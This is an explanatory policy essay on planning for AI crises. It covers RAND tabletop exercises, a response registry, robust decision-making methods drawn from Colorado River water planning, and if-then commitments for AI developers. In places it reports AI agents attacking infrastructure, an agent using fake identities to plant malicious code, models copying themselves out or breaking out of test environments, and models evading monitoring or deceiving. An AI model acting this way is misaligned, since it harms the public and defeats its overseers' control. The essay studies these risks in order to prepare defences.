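In the spring of 2025, RAND began a set of exercises to find out what American officials would need if AI agents attacked the country. They are part of the "Day After AGI" series, named after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, the "robot insurgency".

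Each run took two hours. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

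| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The players' biggest difficulty was not knowing who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if AI agents had acted on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Asking for the worst case would not have told them which policy to choose, because a war with China and a world full of uncontrolled AI agents are both terrible and call for opposite policies.

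The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres the attackers might have reached. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses.

For most of what they wanted to do, the players lacked the means:

- They had no way to shut down selected robots, vehicles or power systems without shutting down all of them, and no list of which to disconnect first.
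- They needed experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days, but most such people work for private companies.
- They had no dependable means of communication if the agents had compromised the telephone network.
- They had no backups for systems such as finance, food supply and health care.
- They had no private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI.
- They didn't know how to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

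They also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

### What an exercise can prove

An exercise can reveal gaps in preparation. If the people who would have to shut down a city's robots don't know how, that is a problem whatever the chance of a robot insurgency. Richard Clarke's 1998 Learjet exercise was useful for the same reason.

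An exercise can't show how likely the disaster is. Many of RAND's players thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but that conclusion depends heavily on the scenario, whose writers had already spread the agents across the world. The four runs also don't confirm it independently, since all the players faced almost the same story. Only the fourth run was made up entirely of current and former officials, and most of the players in the third were junior analysts.

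These runs also provide little evidence about whether the missing tools would work. RAND designed the exercises partly to find out what players wished they had, so a long list was likely. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players some of these tools in later runs, such as the ability to trace an attack quickly. If the players still couldn't agree on a response, tracing attacks would matter less than they had thought.

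The Medicare case is a useful check on the scenario's timing. RAND's players had one week between the first attack and the news that agents had spread worldwide. Even after OpenAI had identified the culprit, its email took nine days to get from an inbox to the Australian prime minister's office.

### Plans that other people can see

Mengesha thinks the main weakness is coordination between organizations. A developer may know what it will do in a crisis, but its cloud provider, the electricity company and the government don't, so they will have the most important conversations for the first time during the emergency.

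Suppose a response works only if five organizations each do their part, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If joint planning raised each organization's chance to 97%, the overall chance would be about 86%. Small improvements at each organization can add up to a large overall improvement. But this calculation assumes that the organizations succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic when one AI system might disrupt all five at once.

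Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but fails to improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicting plans. Organizations could post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

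One advantage of this idea is that nobody has to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. A company that puts the risk at one in a million and a government that puts it at one in ten can still tell each other what they would do. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate change in which people stopped contributing to a shared defence when they didn't know where the dangerous threshold lay, even though they wanted the defence to succeed. Seeing one another's plans might make people more willing to contribute their share.

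The registry could also fill with fantasy documents. Companies would file plans to please a regulator, which is how Alyeska came to write two pages about a large oil spill. Bonds would help only if somebody could prove that a trigger had been met, and companies would have a reason to write vague triggers. Mengesha acknowledges that companies resist precise commitments because they want to keep their freedom to manoeuvre. The plans would be more believable if the authority tested them in surprise drills, as FEMA did at Shoreham.

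### Five questions for the AI plans

The same questions that exposed the oil-spill and evacuation plans can be put to the AI plans.

| Plan | Relevant experience | Resources | Rehearsal | Who bears the cost of failure | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' pauses | Several short pauses in 2026 | Control of their own computers, but not of copies elsewhere | Real pauses lasting weeks | Mostly outsiders | Anthropic names a competitor's progress |
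| Reporting duties | Epidemics and data breaches | Only as good as the developer's monitoring | The Medicare report was voluntary, and slow | Whoever the AI system harms | No deadline until the developer notices |
| The US agencies' practices | Ordinary cyber defence | Vary by developer | Drills recommended, not required | Developers and outsiders | Agents will often find gaps in the controls |
| A national response to escaped AI agents | None on that scale | Players lacked most of what they wanted | Four two-hour exercises | The public | Players doubted that a response would work |

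A plan cannot work without a resource it needs, so in 2025 the United States had no workable response to RAND's scenario. The other arrangements could plausibly handle incidents like those of 2026 if someone notices the incidents.

### The best case for the plans

In 2026, people often stopped the agents quickly once they noticed them. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes how the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, then ended the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour. One agent had used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The institute needed no outside help because it controlled the machines and was watching them.

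Frequent small incidents also give people practice, which nuclear war planners never had. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent and wants countries to get better at absorbing them. Sioux City's firefighters could handle a large crash because they had treated injuries and put out fires before. The comparison holds as long as a serious AI incident is a bigger version of a small one, but it would fail if a more capable model learned to evade the monitoring that caught its predecessors.

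Even an imperfect plan can save time. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that improvising entirely during an AI crisis would probably take too long, and recommends that international bodies keep draft agreements ready for particular situations. Governments might not use the drafts, but would have a starting point. In the Medicare case, a list of whom to call would have saved several days.

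On 10 November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that under the recommendations officials would consider a reporting duty, but the recommendations don't create one or set a start date. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

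Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he also wants an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly.

In November, California and members of Congress made proposals to allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems. None had become law by 23 November, when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asked what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order one, and whether anyone had tested the procedure. A government could start testing the procedure by ordering a developer, without warning, to shut down a harmless model everywhere it runs, and timing how long that takes.

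## Robust decision making: planning without agreed probabilities

The players in RAND's exercise couldn't tell who had attacked the United States, but they found a few measures that made sense whoever it was. Robust decision making (RDM) is a systematic way to look for such measures with a computer model. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set it out in their 2003 book, and many water agencies have since used it.

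The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. In April 1982, Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet set off on a voyage of about two months to retake them. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to use that time to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. One answer is that a model too crude to predict a war might still help planners find the conditions under which a particular fleet would lose.

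### Starting with the plan

Analysts usually settle on a best estimate of the future, or on one set of probabilities, and recommend the option that does best under it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) accepts that this works well when predictions are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails if the forecast is wrong.

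With RDM, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail:

1. The people involved frame the decision. They list their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about, and decide what would count as failure. Analysts build or borrow a model that connects these.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Each combination is one possible future.
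3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
4. Everyone compares the trade-offs, such as paying more now to avoid failure in a drought.
5. They revise the options to deal with the failures they found, and run the model again.

People can do all this without agreeing on the odds. A farmer who expects a long drought and a developer who doesn't can both accept that a water plan would fail if rainfall dropped by 10%.

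### Regret

Analysts often compare options by their regret, which is the gap between how an option does in a given future and how the best available option would have done there. If *u*(*s*, *f*) is the value of option *s* in future *f*, and *t* stands for any of the available options, then

regret(s, f) = maxₜ u(t, f) − u(s, f)

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

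minₛ max_f regret(s, f)

In Hansson's example of the dying lake, maximin told officials to do nothing. The regrets are as follows:

| Option | The chemical works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, because regret leaves out losses that no option could have avoided. Under maximin, officials looked only at the future in which the lake dies whatever they do, and ignored the chance to save it.

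The rule has an odd flaw, though. Its choice between two options can change when a third becomes available, even if the third isn't chosen. Suppose officials could also move the fish to another lake, which would score −8 in every future. Moving the fish would be the best option if the lake dies anyway, so adding the chemical would have a regret of 9 in that future. The largest regrets would then be 9 for adding the chemical, 7 for doing nothing and 8 for moving the fish, so under the rule officials should switch from adding the chemical to doing nothing.

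A single extreme future can also determine the choice under minimax regret. RDM analysts more often count the futures in which an option does acceptably well, for instance by keeping its regret or cost below some limit, so one terrible result counts against an option without ruling it out.

### Finding the conditions for failure

Thousands of runs produce more results than anyone can read. In scenario discovery, analysts look for a simple description that fits most of the failures, such as "rainfall drops by more than 10% and demand grows by more than 20%".

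Analysts often use an algorithm called PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method). It starts with a region that includes every run and repeatedly cuts off a thin slice, such as the wettest 5% of the runs. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the region. This produces a series of smaller and smaller regions, and the analyst picks one.

Two measures help with that choice. Coverage is the share of all failures that the region contains, and density is the share of runs in the region that are failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and a region contains 120 runs, of which 80 are failures. Then

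coverage = 80 / 100 = 80%

density = 80 / 120 ≈ 67%

Outside the region, only 20 of 880 runs fail, or about 2%. The analyst could also have picked a larger or a smaller region:

| Runs in the region | Failures in the region | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95 | 95% | 32% |
| 120 | 80 | 80% | 67% |
| 50 | 45 | 45% | 90% |

With the region of 50 runs, planners would know some conditions that nearly always make the plan fail but would miss more than half the failures. With the region of 300, they would catch almost all the failures but would worry about many futures in which the plan works. Analysts also prefer a region they can describe with two or three conditions, because people have to understand it to plan for it.

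A density of 67% means that the plan failed in 67% of the runs under those conditions. The analysts chose which runs to do, so this isn't the probability that the plan would fail there.

### A water agency in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells wholesale water and treats wastewater in a part of Southern California where towns were rapidly replacing farms. Its 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The agency had not considered climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped it test the plan again.

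Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND built a model of the agency's water supply and ran the plan through 200 futures, up to 2030. The futures differed in six uncertain factors, including the climate, the cost of imported water and whether the agency met its own targets. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate behind the plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

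Scenario discovery traced the high costs to three conditions occurring together: rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected. Otherwise, the plan did reasonably well.

The managers then wanted to know what they had to do immediately and what could wait. RAND compared fixed 25-year schedules with adaptive plans, in which the agency would check every five years whether projected demand exceeded supply and act if the gap passed a set limit.

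| Plan | High-cost futures out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The 2005 plan | About 120 |
| The 2005 plan with a check every five years | About 30 |
| The five-yearly checks, plus more recycling and more water stored for dry years | 25 |
| The 2005 plan with every improvement made early, without checks | Almost none |

The agency chose the plan that had high costs in 25 futures. The plan to make every improvement early would have been safer, but it was the hardest to carry out.

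The checks removed about 90 of the failures, and the extra recycling and storage removed only about five more. RAND lacked good cost figures for the improvements and ranked the plans by difficulty instead, so it is hard to say whether preventing those five failures justified the extra effort. The figure of 30 also assumes that managers in 2020 or 2025 would make the check and then spend the money.

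### Signposts on the Colorado River

RAND describes an adaptive plan as a combination of near-term actions, signposts to monitor, and actions that planners defer until they need them. A signpost is something measurable, such as the level of a reservoir, and planners decide in advance at what value they will change course. They can then avoid paying for a desalination plant that turns out to be unnecessary.

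Planners used signposts on a much larger scale for the Colorado River, which according to ColoradoBiz supplies more than 40 million people. In 2010, seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's big dams, began a study of supply and demand up to 2060. The Bureau's *Technical Report G* (2012) explored four sets of assumptions about the river's flow, six about demand and two about how to run the two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. Combined with many possible sequences of wet and dry years, these produced 23,508 futures.

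One kind of failure was Lake Mead dropping below 1,000 feet above sea level, the lowest level from which southern Nevada could then pump its water. Scenario discovery showed that this was a danger if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

The states and Reclamation compared four packages of measures, such as saving water on farms, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. One package included every measure proposed for the others, and another included only the measures most parties accepted. The smaller package cost less but gave less protection.

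In the model, a manager looked each year at the levels of both reservoirs and at the previous five years of flow. If these dropped below set values, the manager started the next measure on the list. With higher values, the manager acted sooner and Lake Mead ran low in fewer futures, but the cost could be much greater. Even under the adaptive plans, the manager spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

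Signposts also take time to read. Bloom, who extended the study in 2015, simulated a planner who in 2012 gave a severe decline in the river's flow a 25% chance. In one future, the average flow eventually dropped to about 12 million acre-feet, a severe decline. By 2040 the planner had ruled out the hopeful possibilities but still wasn't sure whether the decline was moderate or severe. That may be soon enough for a reservoir, but it would be useless in an epidemic that doubles every few days, and an earthquake may give no warning at all.

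### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, another way to look for robust plans without probabilities. The analyst starts with a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before the plan fails. If the best estimate for the next big flood is 4 metres, a 5-metre levee can cope with an error of 25% and a 6-metre levee with an error of 50%. The 6-metre levee is more robust, and the planner decides whether the difference is worth the cost. RDM analysts instead search the whole range of futures for failures, so they don't need a best estimate to start from. This matters most when the best estimate is poor, because a levee that can cope with a 50% error would still fail in a 9-metre flood.

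### Leaving probability until last

RDM analysts do use probabilities, but usually at the end, when they know which ones matter. Suppose a town is choosing between two water plans, and scenario discovery has shown that the cheaper one fails in a severe drought. The total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Plan | No severe drought | Severe drought |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper plan | 100 | 400 |
| Sturdier plan | 130 | 200 |

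If the chance of a severe drought is *q*, the sturdier plan has the lower expected cost when

130 + 70q < 100 + 300q

which means when *q* is above about 13%. Experts who put the chance at 20% and at 60% can stop arguing, because both should choose the sturdier plan. This is similar to Mueller and Stewart's break-even test, except that the analysts have first searched for the conditions to which the test should apply.

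Congress faced a decision of this kind in 2007, when it was considering whether to renew the federal government's post-9/11 promise to cover insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions to see when renewal would save taxpayers money. The two assumptions that mattered most were the chance of an attack that caused more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would later pay to property owners who had no insurance.

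The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would be expensive because they assumed Congress would pay those owners nothing, an assumption many people found unrealistic. Almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the programme, and by RAND's own assessment, its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

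Clarke could welcome RDM because analysts can include a drought or an attack that nobody expects, without first showing that it is likely. Schneier could welcome it because analysts count what each plan costs in the futures where no disaster happens, as well as in the worst ones. RDM also partly answers Furedi's complaint that there is no end to what could go wrong, because analysts can set aside any danger that wouldn't change the choice between the available plans, however frightening it is.

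### Likelihood hidden in the ranges

Analysts who leave out probabilities still have to choose the range for each assumption and how often to sample each part of it. A critic can say that these choices are implicit judgments of likelihood. Including a 30% drop in rainfall but not a 60% drop implies that the larger drop isn't worth considering.

The Colorado study shows how much the choice can matter. An agreement of 1922 divides the river between upper and lower states. The Bureau of Reclamation estimated how often the upper states would let less than 75 million acre-feet flow downstream over ten years. The share of runs with such a shortfall by 2060 depended mostly on the source of the river flows:

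| Source of the flows | Runs with a shortfall by 2060 |
|---|---|
| Past flows, either measured or reconstructed for earlier centuries | Increase of about 1 percentage point |
| New sequences that follow the drought patterns of earlier centuries | 2% to 8% |
| Climate models | 17% to 25% |

An analyst who pooled all the runs could get almost any figure between 1% and 25% by changing how many came from each source.

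The count of 120 failures in Southern California has the same weakness. If the three conditions were independent and equally common, and accounted for all the failures, each would have had to occur in about 84% of the futures (0.84³ ≈ 0.6), which would make the set very dry. Someone who thought a 10% drop in rain and snow was unlikely could run the same model and get far fewer failures.

RDM's defenders reasonably reply that the conditions under which a plan fails depend much less on how analysts sample futures than the number of failures does. If a plan runs short of water when rainfall drops by 10%, analysts will find this however many dry futures they include, as long as they include some. Planners should therefore take "the plan fails if these three things happen" more seriously than "the plan fails in 120 of 200 futures". But analysts also use counts to judge which plan is more robust,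 so those judgments still depend on the sampling.

Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, point out that the policy that seems most robust can change with the measure of robustness. This happened in the lake example when officials switched from maximin to regret. Analysts can report several measures and let the parties discuss them, which is more honest than hiding the choice of measure. However, a party that wants a particular plan can also look for the measure that favours it.

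### What the model leaves out

A computer can only search the futures that its model can produce. If a model of water supply leaves out dam failures, no run will produce one. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenarios are therefore as much of a problem for RDM as for ordinary risk analysis.

Analysts can at least search the model more thoroughly. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, Robalino and Lempert compared policies in 1,611 futures and concluded that combining the two was most robust. They had looked closely at only six of the model's 30 uncertain factors, so they used an algorithm to search the rest for counter-examples. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence that they had read their model correctly, but it doesn't tell us about anything missing from the model.

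Adaptive plans offer some protection against the unexpected. An agency that checks its water supply every five years will notice a shortage even if it never imagined the cause. Clarke's local preparations have the same advantage.

### The price of robustness

A robust plan usually costs more than the plan that is best for the most likely future. If the town's real chance of a severe drought is 5%, the sturdier plan has an expected cost of $133.5 million and the cheaper one $115 million. The town would pay an extra $30 million for protection worth $11.5 million on average, a net cost of $18.5 million.

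The town may still want to pay, just as a family can sensibly pay more for life insurance than its expected loss. If nobody could have known that the chance was 5%, the $18.5 million is a mistake only in hindsight. Where forecasters have reliable odds, as with house fires, planners should use them, and RDM adds little. A good model is also expensive to build and run, so a small town might do better to spend the money on pipes.

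### Whether it leads to better decisions

RDM's developers accept that they need much more evidence that it improves decisions. Researchers have done some laboratory experiments and field evaluations, but supporters mostly cite case studies. In Southern California, the drop from 120 failures to 25 is a result from the same model that RAND used to design the plan. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis also helped build agreement among customers who doubted climate change. That would be a real achievement, though here too RAND is describing its own project.

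The Colorado River is a harder test, because the river was in serious trouble 13 years after the study. *Colorado River Insights, 2025* (2025) reports that the reservoirs were more than two-thirds empty and that cooperation among the seven states was close to breaking down. The states had known since 2012 that a long drought with low average flows would endanger Lake Mead, and had begun some of the measures that looked worthwhile in most futures.

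The analysts had also warned that these measures might not be enough. Bloom found that if planners put the chance of a severe decline in the river at about 30%, they would probably need bigger changes than any in the study, such as water markets or new pricing. The analysts correctly identified the danger, but the states didn't do enough about it. It would be unfair to blame the method for that, but RDM is meant to help people who disagree choose a plan, and on the Colorado they still disagreed about who should give up water.

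The Bureau of Reclamation still uses these methods. In January 2026, it published a draft comparing five sets of rules for operating the reservoirs after the current ones expire at the end of the year. It explained that there was no scientific consensus on the probabilities of future flows, so it tested how well each alternative would do across a broad range of them. Castle, Fleck and colleagues, who have long experience of the river, praised this part of the draft in their comments. Other experts told Aspen Journalism (*Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, 2026) that the cuts were too small under some scenarios and that the flow estimates didn't allow for the scarcity climate change could bring. The criticism of the flow estimates repeats the earlier objection about ranges.

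The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledges in the summary of its draft, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), that even large and unprecedented cuts may not stabilize the reservoirs in critically dry futures. In those futures, a search for robust plans can show planners that they need new options, but it can't make more water available. Better evidence about the method would come from comparing water agencies that used it with similar agencies that didn't, after both had been through a serious drought.

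## Robust methods applied to choosing AI scenarios

Several people have proposed using RDM or similar methods for AI policy, but nobody appears to have published a completed study that uses RDM to choose which AI scenarios to test. When writing *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* (2026), Drescher knew of no one doing this kind of work in AI governance.

Drescher wants think tanks to use exploratory modelling, which means running a computer model under many different assumptions without treating any run as a forecast. One example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which makes many of the chips AI developers need. A model could combine three kinds of attack, four possible outcomes for the chip factories, three preparations the US government may or may not have made, and two attitudes the Dutch government might take to exporting chipmaking machines. That already gives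 3 × 4 × 2³ × 2 = 192 combinations, which a computer could run quickly but are too many for a panel of experts to discuss.

Drescher writes mostly about how think tanks should respond to political shocks, such as which policy to take to which officials. A developer couldn't use a model built for that to decide which catastrophes to test for. An earlier forum proposal was to simulate companies, governments and users that each follow their own rules, but its author called the outline very rough.

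The nearest completed study has a different aim. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of policies to reduce three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested 31 actions against political manipulation, such as schools teaching digital literacy. A policy could include any selection of these actions, so there were 2³¹, or just over two billion, possible policies.

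The researchers started with short stories about each harm, set about five years in the future. A language model rewrote the stories as if a given policy were in force. A model adjusted to match ratings from the public then scored how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. In simplified form, each policy's total was

total = α × (reduction in harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support)

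where α, β and γ are weights that a policymaker can change. A genetic algorithm, which keeps mixing and altering the best policies found so far, searched for high totals. With equal weights it chose only a few cheap and popular actions. With more weight on reducing harm, it chose many.

Barnett and colleagues varied the weights, which helps a policymaker see how much a recommendation depends on values. But they didn't vary the future or search for conditions under which a policy fails. They also say that their score reflects the harm people think a policy would prevent, not the harm it would prevent. The rewritten story depends on a language model's guess about whether the policy works.

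Climate economists can go further, because they have models that connect emissions with warming and warming with economic damage. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across many versions of such models. The researchers average over the uncertain numbers within each version but assign no probabilities to the versions themselves, and pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret. AI analysts could divide up their uncertainty in the same way. They have some data on how often agents take unauthorized action in tests, so they could average over the uncertainty in that rate. They could then pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret across scenarios where misuse is the greater danger and scenarios where loss of control is.

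### Three testing programmes

Suppose a developer can afford one of three testing programmes. One tests mostly for misuse, another mostly for loss of control, and the third splits the budget between the two. The developer doesn't know which danger will dominate. The table gives invented figures for the losses that would still occur under each programme.

| Programme | Misuse dominates | Loss of control dominates | Worst loss | Largest regret |
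|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse-focused | 20 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Control-focused | 80 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Split | 30 | 92 | 92 | 10 |

Maximin picks the control-focused programme, whose worst loss is 85. Every programme does worst if loss of control dominates, so maximin compares losses only in that future. By choosing this programme over the misuse-focused one, the developer would accept 60 more units of loss in the other future to avoid 15 if loss of control dominates. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) makes the same criticism of maximin in climate policy, where decisions based on it are often too conservative.

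The split programme is the minimax regret choice. The lowest available loss is 20 if misuse dominates and 85 if loss of control dominates, and the split programme's loss is at most 10 units higher in either case.

To compare expected losses, the developer needs the probability *q* that loss of control will dominate:

- misuse-focused: 20 + 80q
- control-focused: 80 + 5q
- split: 30 + 62q

The misuse-focused programme has the lowest expected loss if *q* is below about 0.56, the split programme if *q* is between about 0.56 and 0.88, and the control-focused programme if *q* is above about 0.88.

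These thresholds are useful even if nobody agrees on *q*. Two managers who put it at 10% and 50% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should choose the misuse-focused programme. Managers who put it at 40% and 70% would choose differently, but either could accept the other's choice and add less than three units to the expected loss. At 40%, the expected loss is 52 for the misuse-focused programme and 54.8 for the split one. At 70%, the figures are 76 and 73.4. Both managers should reject the control-focused programme, whose expected loss is at least 82. Even a manager who has no idea what *q* is can see that the control-focused programme makes sense only for someone very confident that loss of control will dominate.

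### Scenarios that expose different weaknesses

RDM would also change how a developer picks the scenarios in a programme. OpenAI starts with dangers that are severe and have a plausible pathway. An RDM analyst would start with the developer's safeguards and look for scenarios in which they fail for different reasons.

Suppose the developer has time for two large exercises. The two most harmful scenarios on its list might be a terrorist asking for help with a virus and another asking for help with a nerve agent. Both mainly test whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether filters catch the ones it answers. If the developer replaced the second scenario with an AI agent breaking out of its test environment, it would also find out whether staff notice unusual activity and know how to stop it.

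In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly advise governments to plan for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody is prepared for. They think plans for harder scenarios often work in easier ones too. Language models did most of the drafting of this RAND report, while the researchers directed and checked it.

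Planners can also use robust methods to distinguish measures that help in many futures from measures that depend on a forecast. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments will benefit from having people who can evaluate AI systems. Strict near-term safety rules are based on a forecast that it will arrive soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs is based on a forecast that it won't.

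Anthropic had some trouble choosing which threats to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy made the company concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small security improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. The limits would hinder both a thief stealing a model and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, so they are less narrow than they look.

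### If-then commitments as signposts

Karnofsky had earlier proposed something like a signpost for AI. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments that require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections aren't ready.

His main example of such a "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model could do this would have to ensure that even determined users couldn't get the advice, and that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the model.

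As with a signpost, people can accept the commitment without agreeing on the odds. Someone who thinks the capability is close will expect important protections soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away will expect the developer to do little except run tests.

But it is much harder to tell whether a model has reached a tripwire than to measure the water level in Lake Mead. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes. Novices could attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. A human expert could play the part of a future AI to show researchers which steps require the most help. The cheapest and most common option is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far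 from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't show that the model is close.

Developers can allow for this with a buffer, by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The size of the buffer depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose safeguards take six months to build, the developer tests every three months, and the relevant score doubles every four and a half months. A model might pass the trigger just after a test, so the developer needs nine months of warning. That is two doublings, so the trigger should be a quarter of the tripwire score. If the score starts doubling every three months, the same trigger gives only six months of warning, and the developer might not notice for the first three, which would leave half the time needed to build the safeguards.

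Developers also have a reason to misread their own tests. Anyone can check a reservoir's level, but a developer largely judges its own models and bears the consequences of that judgment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's own argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

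Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he used to believe, partly because of what he calls a "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that a risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks that if a company paused alone at such a point, other people would probably see it as raising a false alarm.

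He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into giving dangerous help, which took work from many parts of the company. By his account, staff could see how to meet that requirement and worked on it urgently, but the next level of protection seemed too far out of reach to motivate them in the same way. This suggests setting tripwires whose required protections are difficult but achievable.

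A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought Karnofsky's position was inconsistent with his 2024 paper. Karnofsky says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core goal, but his 2024 definition included delaying development when necessary.

People draw opposite lessons from the tripwires that AI seems to have crossed already. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. They conclude that a signpost should lead people to reassess their plans, not set off an automatic response. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists tripwires that people would likely have written in 2020, including apparent deception by an AI model. Since models have now done such things or come close, the post argues that companies should pause.

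A tripwire is easy to pick after seeing what AI has done, so this is weak evidence of what anyone would have promised in 2020. But it points to a problem with Sarma and colleagues' approach, because a company that promises only to reassess can explain away every threshold it crosses.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of signs that should prompt a reassessment: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, similarly treat the scenarios in RAND's exercises as signposts as well as crises. Different policies need different signs. Sarma and colleagues would tighten security in response to what models can do in tests, but wait for measurable effects on employment before expanding help for workers.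 Since retraining programmes take years to set up, governments would have to start building them before those effects appeared.

### Missing models and uncertain losses

Water agencies can check their models against measured rainfall and river flow, but no validated model connects an AI test result with the harm that follows. To turn a score on a cyber test into expected damage, an analyst would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, how well their victims would defend themselves and how much damage each successful attack would do. If each of these four estimates varies tenfold, the estimate of total damage can vary by a factor of 10,000.

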